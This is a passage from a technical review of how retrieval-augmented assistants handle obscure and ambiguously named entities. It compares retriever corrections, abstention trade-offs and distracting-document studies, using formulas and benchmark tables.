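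With k at 50, Contriever's average score was about 0.11, less than twice the 0.0625 (50 / 800) expected from a random ranking. The paper concludes that nearly 90% of valid retrieval opportunities fail. That figure overstates how often retrieval fails on factual questions, since Contriever finds the answer to about half of PopQA's questions on obscure entities. Those questions name the entity, whereas a paragraph about Romanesque architecture doesn't name every Romanesque church.

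Calculating the score takes many searches, so the researchers trained simple models to predict it from an entity's embedding. Across eight retrievers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. For Contriever, the predictions put 79.5% of entities in the right one of three risk bands, but this figure is high partly because most entities are in the riskiest band. When each band counts equally, accuracy is about 50%, compared with 33% for always guessing the same band.

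ARGUS then scans each document for names and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. For each flagged name, it uses BM25 to find two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. It can add this information in two ways:

- It appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document and indexes the copies alongside the original.
- It has a language model write one new version of the document, with short explanations in brackets after the flagged names, and indexes that alongside the original.

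The first approach raised ranking quality by an average of 3.4 points in NDCG@5 and 4.5 points in NDCG@10 across eight retrievers and three sets of tests. The second approach raised it by about half as much. With the retriever BGE-M3, documents in one set had an average of 0.96 flagged names, so the first approach nearly tripled the size of the index.

Most of the benefit came from adding relevant text, regardless of which names it explained. On the ImpliRet dataset, BGE-M3 scored 21.1 with no added text and 21.7 with random Wikipedia paragraphs. It scored 31.4 when the researchers explained every name and 36.2 when they explained only the names flagged as risky. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.5 for explaining every name, so the advantage of choosing names by risk may be closer to 3 points than 5.

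These results are only loosely connected to obscure facts. To study the score, the researchers sampled entities at random without grouping them by popularity. Their tests used searches that require reasoning, and they measured retrieval but not answers. The method also needs a reference text about each entity, which the most obscure ones lack. For example, ARGUS can't add information about a village if the only page about it is already in the index.

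Shared names create a further risk because ARGUS looks up reference paragraphs by name. If a document about the Argentine river calls it only the "Colorado River", the lookup could return a paragraph about the American one. The retriever might then find the document more often, but the generator would also receive details about the wrong river. Passing only the original document to the generator would avoid this.

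### Entity information in the retriever

TABi, the method that Leszczynski and colleagues published in 2022, teaches a retriever what type of thing a question is about. The researchers used 113 types, such as athlete and politician. During training, the method minimises

0.1 × type loss + 0.9 × entity loss

The entity loss moves a question's embedding towards the right entity's page. The type loss moves questions about the same type of entity closer together, so what the retriever learns from questions about famous athletes can help it with questions about obscure ones.

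On the AmbER sets, adding the type loss helped most with less popular entities. The retriever ranked the right page first for 72.1% of questions about them, up from 66.3%, while the figure for the most popular entities rose from 71.3% to 74.3%. With type labels on only 5% of the training examples, the method kept 79% of its gain on less popular entities. Broader training data made a larger difference than the type loss. Even without that loss, the retriever beat an earlier one by 29.4 points on less popular entities, which Leszczynski and colleagues attribute largely to training on several kinds of task instead of one.

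The method also limits how often an entity can serve as a hard negative, in proportion to how often it is the right answer. Without this limit, a page about an obscure person would appear in training mostly as a wrong answer. The limit would be a sensible addition to propensity weighting, which corrects only the right answers.

Types separate George Washington the baseball player from the president, but they can't separate two rivers called Colorado. To tell the rivers apart, the retriever needs information about each one. Yamada and colleagues give it a separate embedding for each of 7.2 million Wikipedia entities. They take passages that link to an entity, hide its name, and average the embeddings that a language model gives to the hidden word. The average represents the kind of context in which the entity appears.

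When a question or passage arrives, a dictionary finds the names in it and looks up their entities. The retriever then calculates

new embedding = text embedding + Σ weight × entity embedding

with some rescaling. The weights depend on the rest of the text. If a name is ambiguous, the dictionary returns every candidate, and the retriever has to give more weight to the right one. A team can add an entity later without retraining the retriever.

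On EntityQuestions, this raised the top-20 hit rate of a DPR-style retriever from 56.8% to 69.4%, just below BM25's rate. Adding it to an off-the-shelf BGE model raised the rate from 71.0% to 76.8% and barely changed the rate on Natural Questions (82.3% and 82.4%). Yamada and colleagues sorted the questions into ten bands by the number of Wikipedia links to the entity. Their DPR-style version roughly matched BM25 on the rarer entities and did much better on the common ones.

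In one control experiment, they filled the entity embeddings with random numbers, and the hit rate still rose to 64.9%, achieving about two-thirds of the full gain. Random numbers contain no knowledge about an entity, but they give the question and the right passage the same distinctive tag. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising names reliably, which keyword search already does.

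The remaining third depends on Wikipedia passages that link to the entity. A person with no Wikipedia page gets no embedding, and one with a single incoming link gets an embedding based on a single passage. Yamada and colleagues measured only retrieval, and none of their main tests focused on shared names.

### Combining keyword and dense search

Dense retrievers and BM25 have different weaknesses, so using both is an obvious remedy. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) combines them to fill in incomplete facts such as "Bruno Zevi, educated at, ?". The system lists other ways to express the relation, such as "alma mater". BM25 then looks for passages that contain both the name and one of these phrases, while Contriever, a dense retriever, searches with an ordinary question.

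The system merges the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage as

Σ 1 / (c + rank)

over the two retrievers. Alam and colleagues set c to 0. A passage that BM25 ranks first and Contriever ranks 50th then scores 1.02, slightly more than the 1.00 of a passage that both rank second. With c at 60, a common choice, the second passage would win easily. A low c therefore protects passages that only one retriever finds, which suits rare names.

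Alam and colleagues tested their system's answers as well as its retrieval. On the rarest facts, it got 56.8% exactly right, compared with 43.0% and 40.8% for two earlier RAG systems. The earlier systems used smaller generators, but with a generator of similar size, the new system still got 52.8%. It also had GPT-4o mini summarise the passages first, so retrieval may not explain the whole lead.

Combining the two retrievers improved accuracy by two or three percentage points when the rest of the system stayed the same. Across facts of all frequencies, the system got 64.8% right with both retrievers, 62.6% with BM25 alone and 61.7% with Contriever alone. A fact counts as "rare" here if its two entities seldom appear in the same sentence, so a rare fact can still concern a famous person.

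### Filters that narrow the search

A metadata filter restricts the search to documents with a particular label. For example, if someone asks about the Colorado River in Argentina, the system could search only pages labelled "Argentina", which would exclude most pages about the American river.

In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) first measured that competition using documents from Wyoming's transport department. They kept the same 32 questions and the documents that answered them, but increased the collection from 54 to 1,128 documents. The share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%. Across seven states' transport departments, smaller document categories tended to lose more places to other categories.

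The researchers then compared two kinds of filter. A hard filter chooses one category and ignores the rest. Soft scoping searches both the most likely categories and the whole collection, then merges the results, so a wrong guess about the category can't exclude the right page. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four collections.

| Collection | No filter | Hard filter | Soft scoping |
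|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming transport documents | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Mixed business-style documents | 78.2 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| News questions needing several documents | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Academic exam questions | 51.4 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

The hard filter lost 21.8 points on the business-style documents because the model choosing the category was right only 33% of the time. Soft scoping gained 4.5 points there and made no significant difference elsewhere. However, its answers on the business-style documents followed the retrieved text less closely, with the score falling from 0.77 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small language model that wrote the answers also judged both measures.

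For obscure entities, a hard filter is most dangerous when names are ambiguous. If the system assigns "Colorado River" to "United States", it can't retrieve the Argentine page at all. Subedi and colleagues didn't sort their questions by the popularity of the subject, so we still don't know how much soft scoping would help with obscure subjects.

### Rewriting the question

Many RAG systems have a language model reword the question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces four other retriever biases, toward short documents, exact word matches, early answers and repeated names. They compared pairs of documents that gave the same answer but differed in one of these features. Simple rewording reduced the measured bias by 54%, more than any other method they tried.

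Much of that reduction seems to be an illusion. The researchers measured bias with the t-statistic,

t = average score difference / (standard deviation / √number of pairs)

If rewording leaves the average difference at 0.2 but doubles the standard deviation, t halves even though the retriever still favours the same documents equally on average. Consistent with this, rewording made the scores depend more on the answer's position and on repeated names.

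A harder test used 250 pairs of documents. In each pair, one document had all four favoured features but no answer, and the other had the answer. With the original questions, three retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of pairs. With reworded questions, the figures were 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6%.

Another method, HyDE, has the language model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages similar to it. HyDE did better on the hard test, scoring 20% with one retriever and 2.8–4.0% with the other two. The highest score, 26%, came from a language model trained further on the source document for each test pair. An assistant could not do this training until it had found the document.

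HyDE could be risky for obscure entities, because the model has to write a hypothetical passage about something it may have learned little about. If the question is about a lesser-known Colorado River and the model describes the American one, the search will look for pages similar to that description. Goyal and colleagues didn't test popularity bias or check the final answers. Any study of rewriting for obscure entities should report hit rates by popularity band, since noisier scores alone can't raise those rates much.

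### Agents that search repeatedly

Many assistants now work as agents, which search, read the results and then decide whether to search again. Repeated searches with the same retriever aren't independent, since a page that is hard to find with one question is usually hard to find with a similar one. If each search had a 50% chance of finding the right page, five independent searches would find it 97% of the time, but five searches that tend to fail together would find it less often.

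*ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 search sessions by an agent and found that later searches mostly repeated earlier results. The second search returned 7.6 new documents out of ten, the third 6.6, and searches from the eighth onward an average of 3.9. The agent had seen about 24 different documents after three searches, so repeated search works partly like retrieving more documents in one search (a larger k).

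How much this helps depends on whether the agent can reach pages that the retriever ranks very low. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested how well agents find papers that inspired new research. The retriever's top 100 contained 70% of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. They also dropped many of the right papers they did find. This task may be harder than looking up an obscure entity, because a question about an entity usually names it.

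More searching doesn't reliably produce better answers either. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared six agents using the same retriever and found that search effort was only weakly related to answer quality. Useful evidence often appeared early in the search, and the best agents made far fewer redundant searches.

Developers can train agents on obscure subjects. *SearchArt* (2026) builds its training tasks around Wikipedia entities with few links, so that the agent can't rely on memory. It also requires each entity to have enough connections to support a question with several steps. This requirement excludes some of the most obscure entities, which may have only one or two recorded facts.

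Another approach is to train the retriever for the agent's searches. *Agentic-R* (2026) did this and outscored a retriever trained for RAG by about 3 points on multi-step questions and 2 points on simpler ones. The simpler questions included PopQA, but the published averages don't separate obscure entities from famous ones. No study appears to have reported how much repeated search helps at different levels of entity popularity.

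Unlike a single search, an agent can notice a mistake. If the first results describe the American river, it can search again for "Colorado River Patagonia". But an agent that doesn't realise the page is about the wrong river will accept it and stop searching.

### How the methods compare

The table sets out what a recommender correction would have to beat. None of the answer checks in it separate wrong answers from abstentions.

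| Method | What it needs | What it improved | Were answers checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training questions | A database of facts and further training | Hit rate for obscure PopQA entities, from 52.3% to 74.5% | Yes, by exact match |
| Extra text in the index | A reference text about each entity | NDCG@5 by 3.4 points, on searches not chosen for obscurity | No |
| Entity types | Type labels on some training examples | Right page first for less popular namesakes, from 66.3% to 72.1% | No |
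| Entity embeddings | Wikipedia passages that link to the entity | Hit rate on EntityQuestions, from 56.8% to 69.4% | No |
| Keyword and dense search together | Two indexes and alternative phrases for each relation | Correct answers by 2–3 points over either search alone | Yes, by exact match |
| Soft scoping | Document categories, set by hand or found automatically | Correct answers by 4.5 points on one of four collections | Yes, by a language model |
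| Rewording the question | A language model call before each search | Measured bias by 54%, partly because scores became noisier | No |
| Repeated search | Several searches per question | Unknown for obscure entities | Yes, but not by popularity |

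## Does better retrieval make the assistant less confidently wrong?

A higher hit rate doesn't guarantee fewer confident errors. A better retriever misses less often, but when it does miss, the pages it returns may look more relevant, which can lead the assistant to answer when it should decline.

Suppose an assistant has a hit rate of 0.5 and answers half of its misses. As in the first section's example, 90% of its answers are wrong after a miss and 5% after a hit. Its confident errors are

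0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25

A new retriever then raises the hit rate to 0.6, but its wrong pages are more convincing, so the assistant now answers 80% of its misses:

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.318

The hit rate has risen by 10 percentage points, and confident errors have risen by almost 7.

Studies that count only right answers, as *RPDR* does, can't detect such a change.

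### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text could answer them, then counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group. A text counted as sufficient if it supported a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one, so a language model could judge sufficiency without knowing the truth. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

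The usual test for a hit checks whether the words of the right answer appear in the text. It agreed with the human labels in only 81% of cases, and 13% of the texts that passed it were insufficient. But sufficiency is also an imperfect measure, because if a question gives only a person's name, a page about someone else with that name can count as sufficient by offering a plausible answer.

The strongest models in the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the text was insufficient, although Claude declined more than the other two. Retrieval also made all three less likely to decline. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of that fall is desirable, since the retrieved text often contained the answer.

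The models also got 35–62% of questions right when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and some texts supplied one missing piece that the model could combine with what it knew. An assistant that declined whenever its text was insufficient would lose these right answers. It would probably lose fewer on obscure facts, because the study used multi-step questions and questions about recent events. On PopQA, only about 10% of GPT-3's answers after a retrieval miss were right.

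The problem persists in newer models, at least small ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. One of its three question sets had no definite answers, and the other two came with text from which the answer was missing. The researchers measured whether each model more strongly favoured starting its reply with an answer or with a phrase such as "I don't know", and this matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

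Nguyen and colleagues also examined the models' internal components. A small set in the earlier layers made answering more likely. Others in later layers made it less likely, but their effect was often too weak to change the outcome. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but their outputs didn't fully reflect it. A small classifier based on these components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did alone, and cut unnecessary refusals by well over half. That reduction matters for obscure facts because simply making a model more cautious would increase unnecessary refusals.

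### Memory against retrieved text

A generator has no separate step in which it chooses between its memory and the retrieved text. It computes a score for each possible next word, and both sources affect the score. In a simplified model with two candidate answers, one that memory supports with strength m and one that the text supports with strength t, the chance that the generator gives the remembered answer is

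exp(m) / (exp(m) + exp(t))

Suppose the retriever returns a namesake's page that supports a wrong answer with a strength of 3. The generator still gives the right answer 88% of the time if the subject is famous and memory supports that answer with a strength of 5, but only 12% of the time if the subject is obscure and memory supports it with a strength of 1. The wrong page does far more damage when the subject is obscure, but a correct page also does more good, because it only has to override a weak false memory.

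This picture broadly fits the earlier findings that misleading documents often make GPT-4o give up right answers and that models rely more on text when their confidence is low. But neither finding isolates the effect of popularity. Doing so would require giving a model equally convincing false passages about famous and obscure entities and asking the same types of question about both.

If a model has stored an obscure fact but can't recall it, a related passage might prompt its memory even without stating the answer. Calderon and colleagues often found this kind of recall failure, and in the study by Joren and colleagues, some texts helped even though they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. But a passage about a famous namesake could prompt the wrong memory.

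### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The test's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out fully right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In the first version of the test, models had no documents and could not search.

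In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version that uses the same formula but leaves out the questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

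| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

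The differences between models show that a model can lack knowledge without guessing often. Developers can also reduce guessing quickly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor.

These rates are only a rough guide to what an assistant that searches does when retrieval misses the right page. The generator still receives a page, which may make it more likely to answer than it would be from memory alone. The test also doesn't sort its questions by how obscure their subjects are.

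### Rare entities and invented ones

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about niche and invented artworks and research papers. The niche items were real works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and struggled more with the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a niche item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. With only 50 questions in each category, the size of the difference is uncertain.

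Jung and Gonen (2026) studied the same contrast on a larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They built more than 60,000 plausible names and terms by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They then compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 appearances in the collection) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, how often models declined on invented concepts correlated more strongly with how often they declined on rare concepts (0.755) than on common ones (0.322).

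Models that decline more questions about invented concepts also tend to decline more questions about rare real ones, and Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests of abstention. Models can still decline the two at different rates, so the correlation is compatible with the gap that Fan and colleagues found. It also points to a problem for truthful assistants, because a model that rightly declines questions about invented concepts may also decline questions about rare ones that it could have answered correctly.

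Search separates invented concepts from rare entities, but it can make rare entities riskier to ask about. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often decline questions about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for a rare entity usually finds something, even if it is only a page about a different entity with the same name.

Search also doesn't ensure that an answer matches its sources. Fan and colleagues had models hold three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a second system opened the sources and checked the claims. These are the results for research questions, in per cent of claims:

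| Model | Unsupported claims, no search | Unsupported claims, search | Bad reference, search | Source doesn't support the claim, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 52.6 | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, most failures involved a real source that didn't support the claim. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Across all four fields, the average failure rate with search was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2, both of which now have successors. An unsupported claim can be true, so these figures aren't rates of confident error. They do suggest that long answers can often go wrong even when the search finds a relevant source, and a better retriever can't prevent that.

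### What declining costs

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to answer when they have to rely on memory. Each question named a random entity from Wikidata and asked for a short overview with three specific facts. The test first checked whether the answer resembled the entity's Wikipedia description.

GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 10.1%. About 8% of each model's answers failed the check for matching the entity. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 46 answers that passed and 4 that failed, while GPT-5 gave about 83 that passed and 7 that failed. GPT-5 mini's greater caution meant about 3 fewer failed answers, but also about 37 fewer that passed. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models' knowledge rather than their caution.

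Results from two smaller models show that declining questions can lead to a much smaller loss of good answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave matching answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% and gave bad answers to 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and gave bad answers to 58.7%. Since Llama gave as many matching answers as Gemma, it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Robertson and colleagues recommend that a model that declines also tell users where to find reliable information.

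The formula shows both sides of the trade for an assistant that searches. In the first section's example, the hit rate is 0.5 and the assistant answers 80% of its misses. If it answers only 20% of them, and is still wrong in 90% of those answers, its confident errors fall from 38.5% of all questions to

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 11.5%

Right answers fall too, from

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.95 = 51.5%

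to 48.5%. The assistant avoids 27 wrong answers in every 100 questions and loses three right ones. The table compares this with other changes, in per cent of all questions.

| Change | Confident errors | Right answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Raise the hit rate to 0.7 | 25.1 | 68.9 | 6.0 |
| Answer only 20% of misses | 11.5 | 48.5 | 40.0 |
| Answer only 20% of misses, but also decline 20% of hits | 11.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
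| Raise the hit rate to 0.7 and answer only 20% of misses | 8.9 | 67.1 | 24.0 |

In this example, declining more misses prevents about twice as many confident errors as the better retriever does, but only the better retriever adds right answers. The fourth row is more realistic than the third, because an assistant can't tell exactly which searches have failed. Wrongly declining a fifth of the hits loses another 9.5 right answers per 100 questions and prevents almost no further errors.

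The number of right answers lost for each error avoided also depends on how much the generator remembers. Suppose half of its answers after a miss are right, which is closer to what Joren and colleagues found than the 10% in the example. Answering 20% of misses instead of 80% then lowers confident errors from 22.5% to 7.5% and right answers from 67.5% to 52.5%, so the assistant loses one right answer for each error it avoids. As models remember more, declining after every miss will lose more right answers.

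### Rarity as a warning sign

An assistant needs a signal that it may answer a question wrongly before it can decide to search again or decline to answer. The rarity of the entity in the question is an obvious candidate, since both retrievers and generators do worse on obscure entities.

Li and colleagues' 2024 detector, which decides whether a question needs retrieval, doesn't rely on word counts alone to measure rarity. They point out that text frequencies are hard to compute for questions a system hasn't seen before. They started from expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and adapted it to generated text. A large gap suggests that the model knows less about a subject than its confidence implies. An assistant that always searches could use the same kind of signal after the search to decide how far to trust the result.

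Word counts are also less reliable when entities share a name. "Colorado River" is a common phrase, so a detector that counted it would treat a question about the Argentine river as safe. A better detector would look for both a small number of documents about the entity and other entities with the same name. For entities with Wikipedia pages, the site's lists of namesakes could show whether a name is shared.

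When a question is about an obscure entity, the assistant should search again before it considers declining to answer. With *RPDR*'s retriever, GPT-3.5 answered 41.4% of PopQA's questions about obscure entities correctly, and an assistant that declined them all would lose those answers. If a second search found the right page for 40% of the misses, it would raise the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The assistant could then decline most of the remaining misses, which gives the last row of the table. Only flagged questions would need a second search, so the average delay could stay small.

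For the decision to decline, rarity could join other signals. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the generator's stated confidence and a judgment of whether the text was sufficient. The assistant declines when the predicted risk is too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were right by up to 10%, though it didn't help Gemma on one set of difficult multi-step questions. A team could add rarity as a third input:

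P(wrong) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficiency + b₃ × rarity)

Fitting the weights to questions with known answers would show whether rarity adds anything to the other two signals. If b₃ were close to zero, those signals would already cover it. Like calibration by popularity band, fitting the weights requires enough labelled questions about obscure entities.

A sufficiency check can approve a namesake's page, so the assistant also needs to check that the page concerns the right entity. The method in Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does something related. It takes each name, number and noun phrase in an answer, finds the most relevant part of the retrieved text, and computes

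support = w₁ × name match + w₂ × similarity of meaning + w₃ × (number match + bonus)

The bonus applies if that part of the text contains key terms from the question. The method then repeats the calculation after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, because an accidental match is more likely to disappear than a real one. The researchers used the resulting scores to train a language model as a checker.

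The checker ranked an unsupported answer as riskier than a supported one 87.6% of the time with Llama 2 13B, compared with 84.2% for the best alternative. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 84.7% and 82.4%. All the models tested are several years old. Jia and colleagues also note that missing evidence can limit the method.

This check compares the answer with the page but doesn't verify that the page is the right one. If the retriever returns the American Colorado River's page for a question about the Argentine river, and the assistant copies the length correctly, the number matches and the answer looks well supported. The answer might also get the bonus for the words "Colorado River".

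To catch that error, the assistant has to compare the page with the question before it answers. It could list the identifying details in the question, such as "Argentina", and check whether the page is about an entity that fits them. People who tried the AmbER questions almost always chose the right page, so such details are often enough to identify it.

It is less certain whether a language model would notice a mismatch. In the tests by Jung and Gonen, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented terms as real in 2.8% of cases when asked whether the term existed, and in 35.0% when asked what it meant. But for invented names of events, works and places, the rates were 29.3% and 28.6%, so asking directly made almost no difference. A separate question about identity may therefore work for some kinds of entity and fail for others, and a team would have to test it on shared names before relying on it.

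## What does the correction cost in relevance and robustness?

A correction that helps with obscure subjects can make an assistant worse at common ones and put more misleading text in the generator's input. Both problems shrink if the system applies the correction only to questions that need it. Reliability is harder to protect because there are few other pages to check little-seen ones against, so a system that promotes little-seen pages also promotes some errors and planted claims.

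### What common questions lose

Popularity is often good evidence of what a user means, so a retriever that ignores it will misread many ordinary questions. Suppose 90% of an assistant's questions are about common subjects and 10% are about obscure ones. A correction raises the hit rate for obscure questions from 40% to 60% and lowers it for common questions from 95% to 92%. The overall hit rate then falls from

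0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

to

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%

In every 1,000 questions, the assistant gains 20 hits on obscure subjects and loses 27 on common ones. It would break even if the hit rate for common questions fell by

20 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 2.2 points

This limit depends heavily on the mix of questions. If half of them were about obscure subjects, the limit would be a loss of 20 points on the common ones, but if only 1% were, it would be just 0.2 points. A correction can therefore improve the score on a test with equal numbers of each but make a deployed assistant worse.

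In *RPDR*, training on all 86,000 synthetic questions raised the hit rate for obscure entities by 19.8 points but lowered it for famous ones by 6.6. If 90% of questions were about famous entities and 10% about obscure ones, the average hit rate would fall by about 4 points. Training on only a filtered subset of the questions raised both rates, so improving retrieval for obscure entities doesn't always make it worse for famous ones.

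The average hit rate may also be the wrong measure because it treats all misses as equally bad. A miss on a famous subject often does no harm, since the generator can answer without the page. Suppose the assistant gives a confident error after 30% of its misses on common questions, 72% of its misses on obscure ones and 5% of all hits. In the example, the correction then reduces confident errors from 10.1% to 9.5% of all questions, even though it also lowers the hit rate. Confident errors would rise only if more than about 55% of the misses on common questions led to them. That could happen if a convincing page about a namesake replaced the missing page, since misleading documents often made GPT-4o give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

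An average over questions also leaves out harm to the people the answers describe. Few users may ask about a little-known music teacher, but the teacher could still lose a job if an answer falsely reports a criminal record. A team that cares about such harm could set a minimum hit rate for common questions, then improve retrieval for obscure ones as far as that minimum allows.

The correction need not apply to every question. Suppose a detector flags 80% of obscure questions and 10% of common ones, and the system applies the correction only to flagged questions. The hit rate for obscure questions rises to 56%, the rate for common ones falls only to 94.7%, and the average rises to 90.8%. This assumes that the hit rate for flagged common questions falls by the same three points as before. It would probably fall further, because a detector that looks for shared names will flag the questions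 for which popularity is useful evidence. The average still improves unless that rate falls by more than about 18 points.

A shared name alone is therefore a poor trigger for the correction. A better trigger is a shared name plus a detail that doesn't fit the famous entity, such as "Argentina" in a question about the Colorado River.

### Distracting documents

Changing the ranking also changes what the generator reads alongside the right page. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how easily an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

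DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE)

A passage with a score of 0.9 leads the model to attempt an answer nine times out of ten. The score roughly measures how often the model makes a confident error, although the model may sometimes answer correctly from memory.

The group then placed irrelevant passages next to the right one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions for three of the seven models.

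| Model | Right passage alone | With a weak distractor (DE below 0.2) | With a strong distractor (DE above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |

Across all seven, a strong distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker made those in the top five even more distracting. A better retriever may therefore make fewer mistakes but more convincing ones, as in the previous section's example. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) also found that moving relevant passages to the front doesn't prevent wrong answers if distracting passages remain in the list.

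Text unrelated to the question seems less harmful. The 2024 paper *The Power of Noise* reported that adding random documents could raise accuracy by up to about 35%. If that were generally true, a correction that brought in unrelated obscure pages might be harmless or even useful.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and traced most of it to the original set-up. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the system cut off all output after 15. Many answers stopped halfway, or the model replied that it had found nothing even though the right passage was there. Adding random documents changed how often these failures happened. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly with only the correct passage and 68.7% with 12 random documents added, because without them it mostly wrote placeholder text instead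 of an answer.

The benefit of adding random passages disappeared when models had a normal chat format, room for 100 tokens and no instruction to keep answers so short. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 87.0% with the correct passage alone to 85.1% with 14 random ones added. Four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, one of the five, Qwen2.5, still gained about two points, so random text may occasionally help.

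Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, found a similar contrast on questions that require facts from several documents. They varied the number of documents but kept the total length the same. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did 5–10% better with fewer related documents, while Qwen2 hardly changed. But when the extra documents were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models improved as the number rose. Part of this improvement may come from the study's design, because the researchers replaced each removed document with more text from the remaining articles, so a random paragraph may have taken the place of related and more distracting text.

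Newer models seem less sensitive to either kind. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a long source document, either alone or with other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The table shows the percentage of 270 questions answered correctly.

| Model | Source alone | With four related documents | With four unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
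| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

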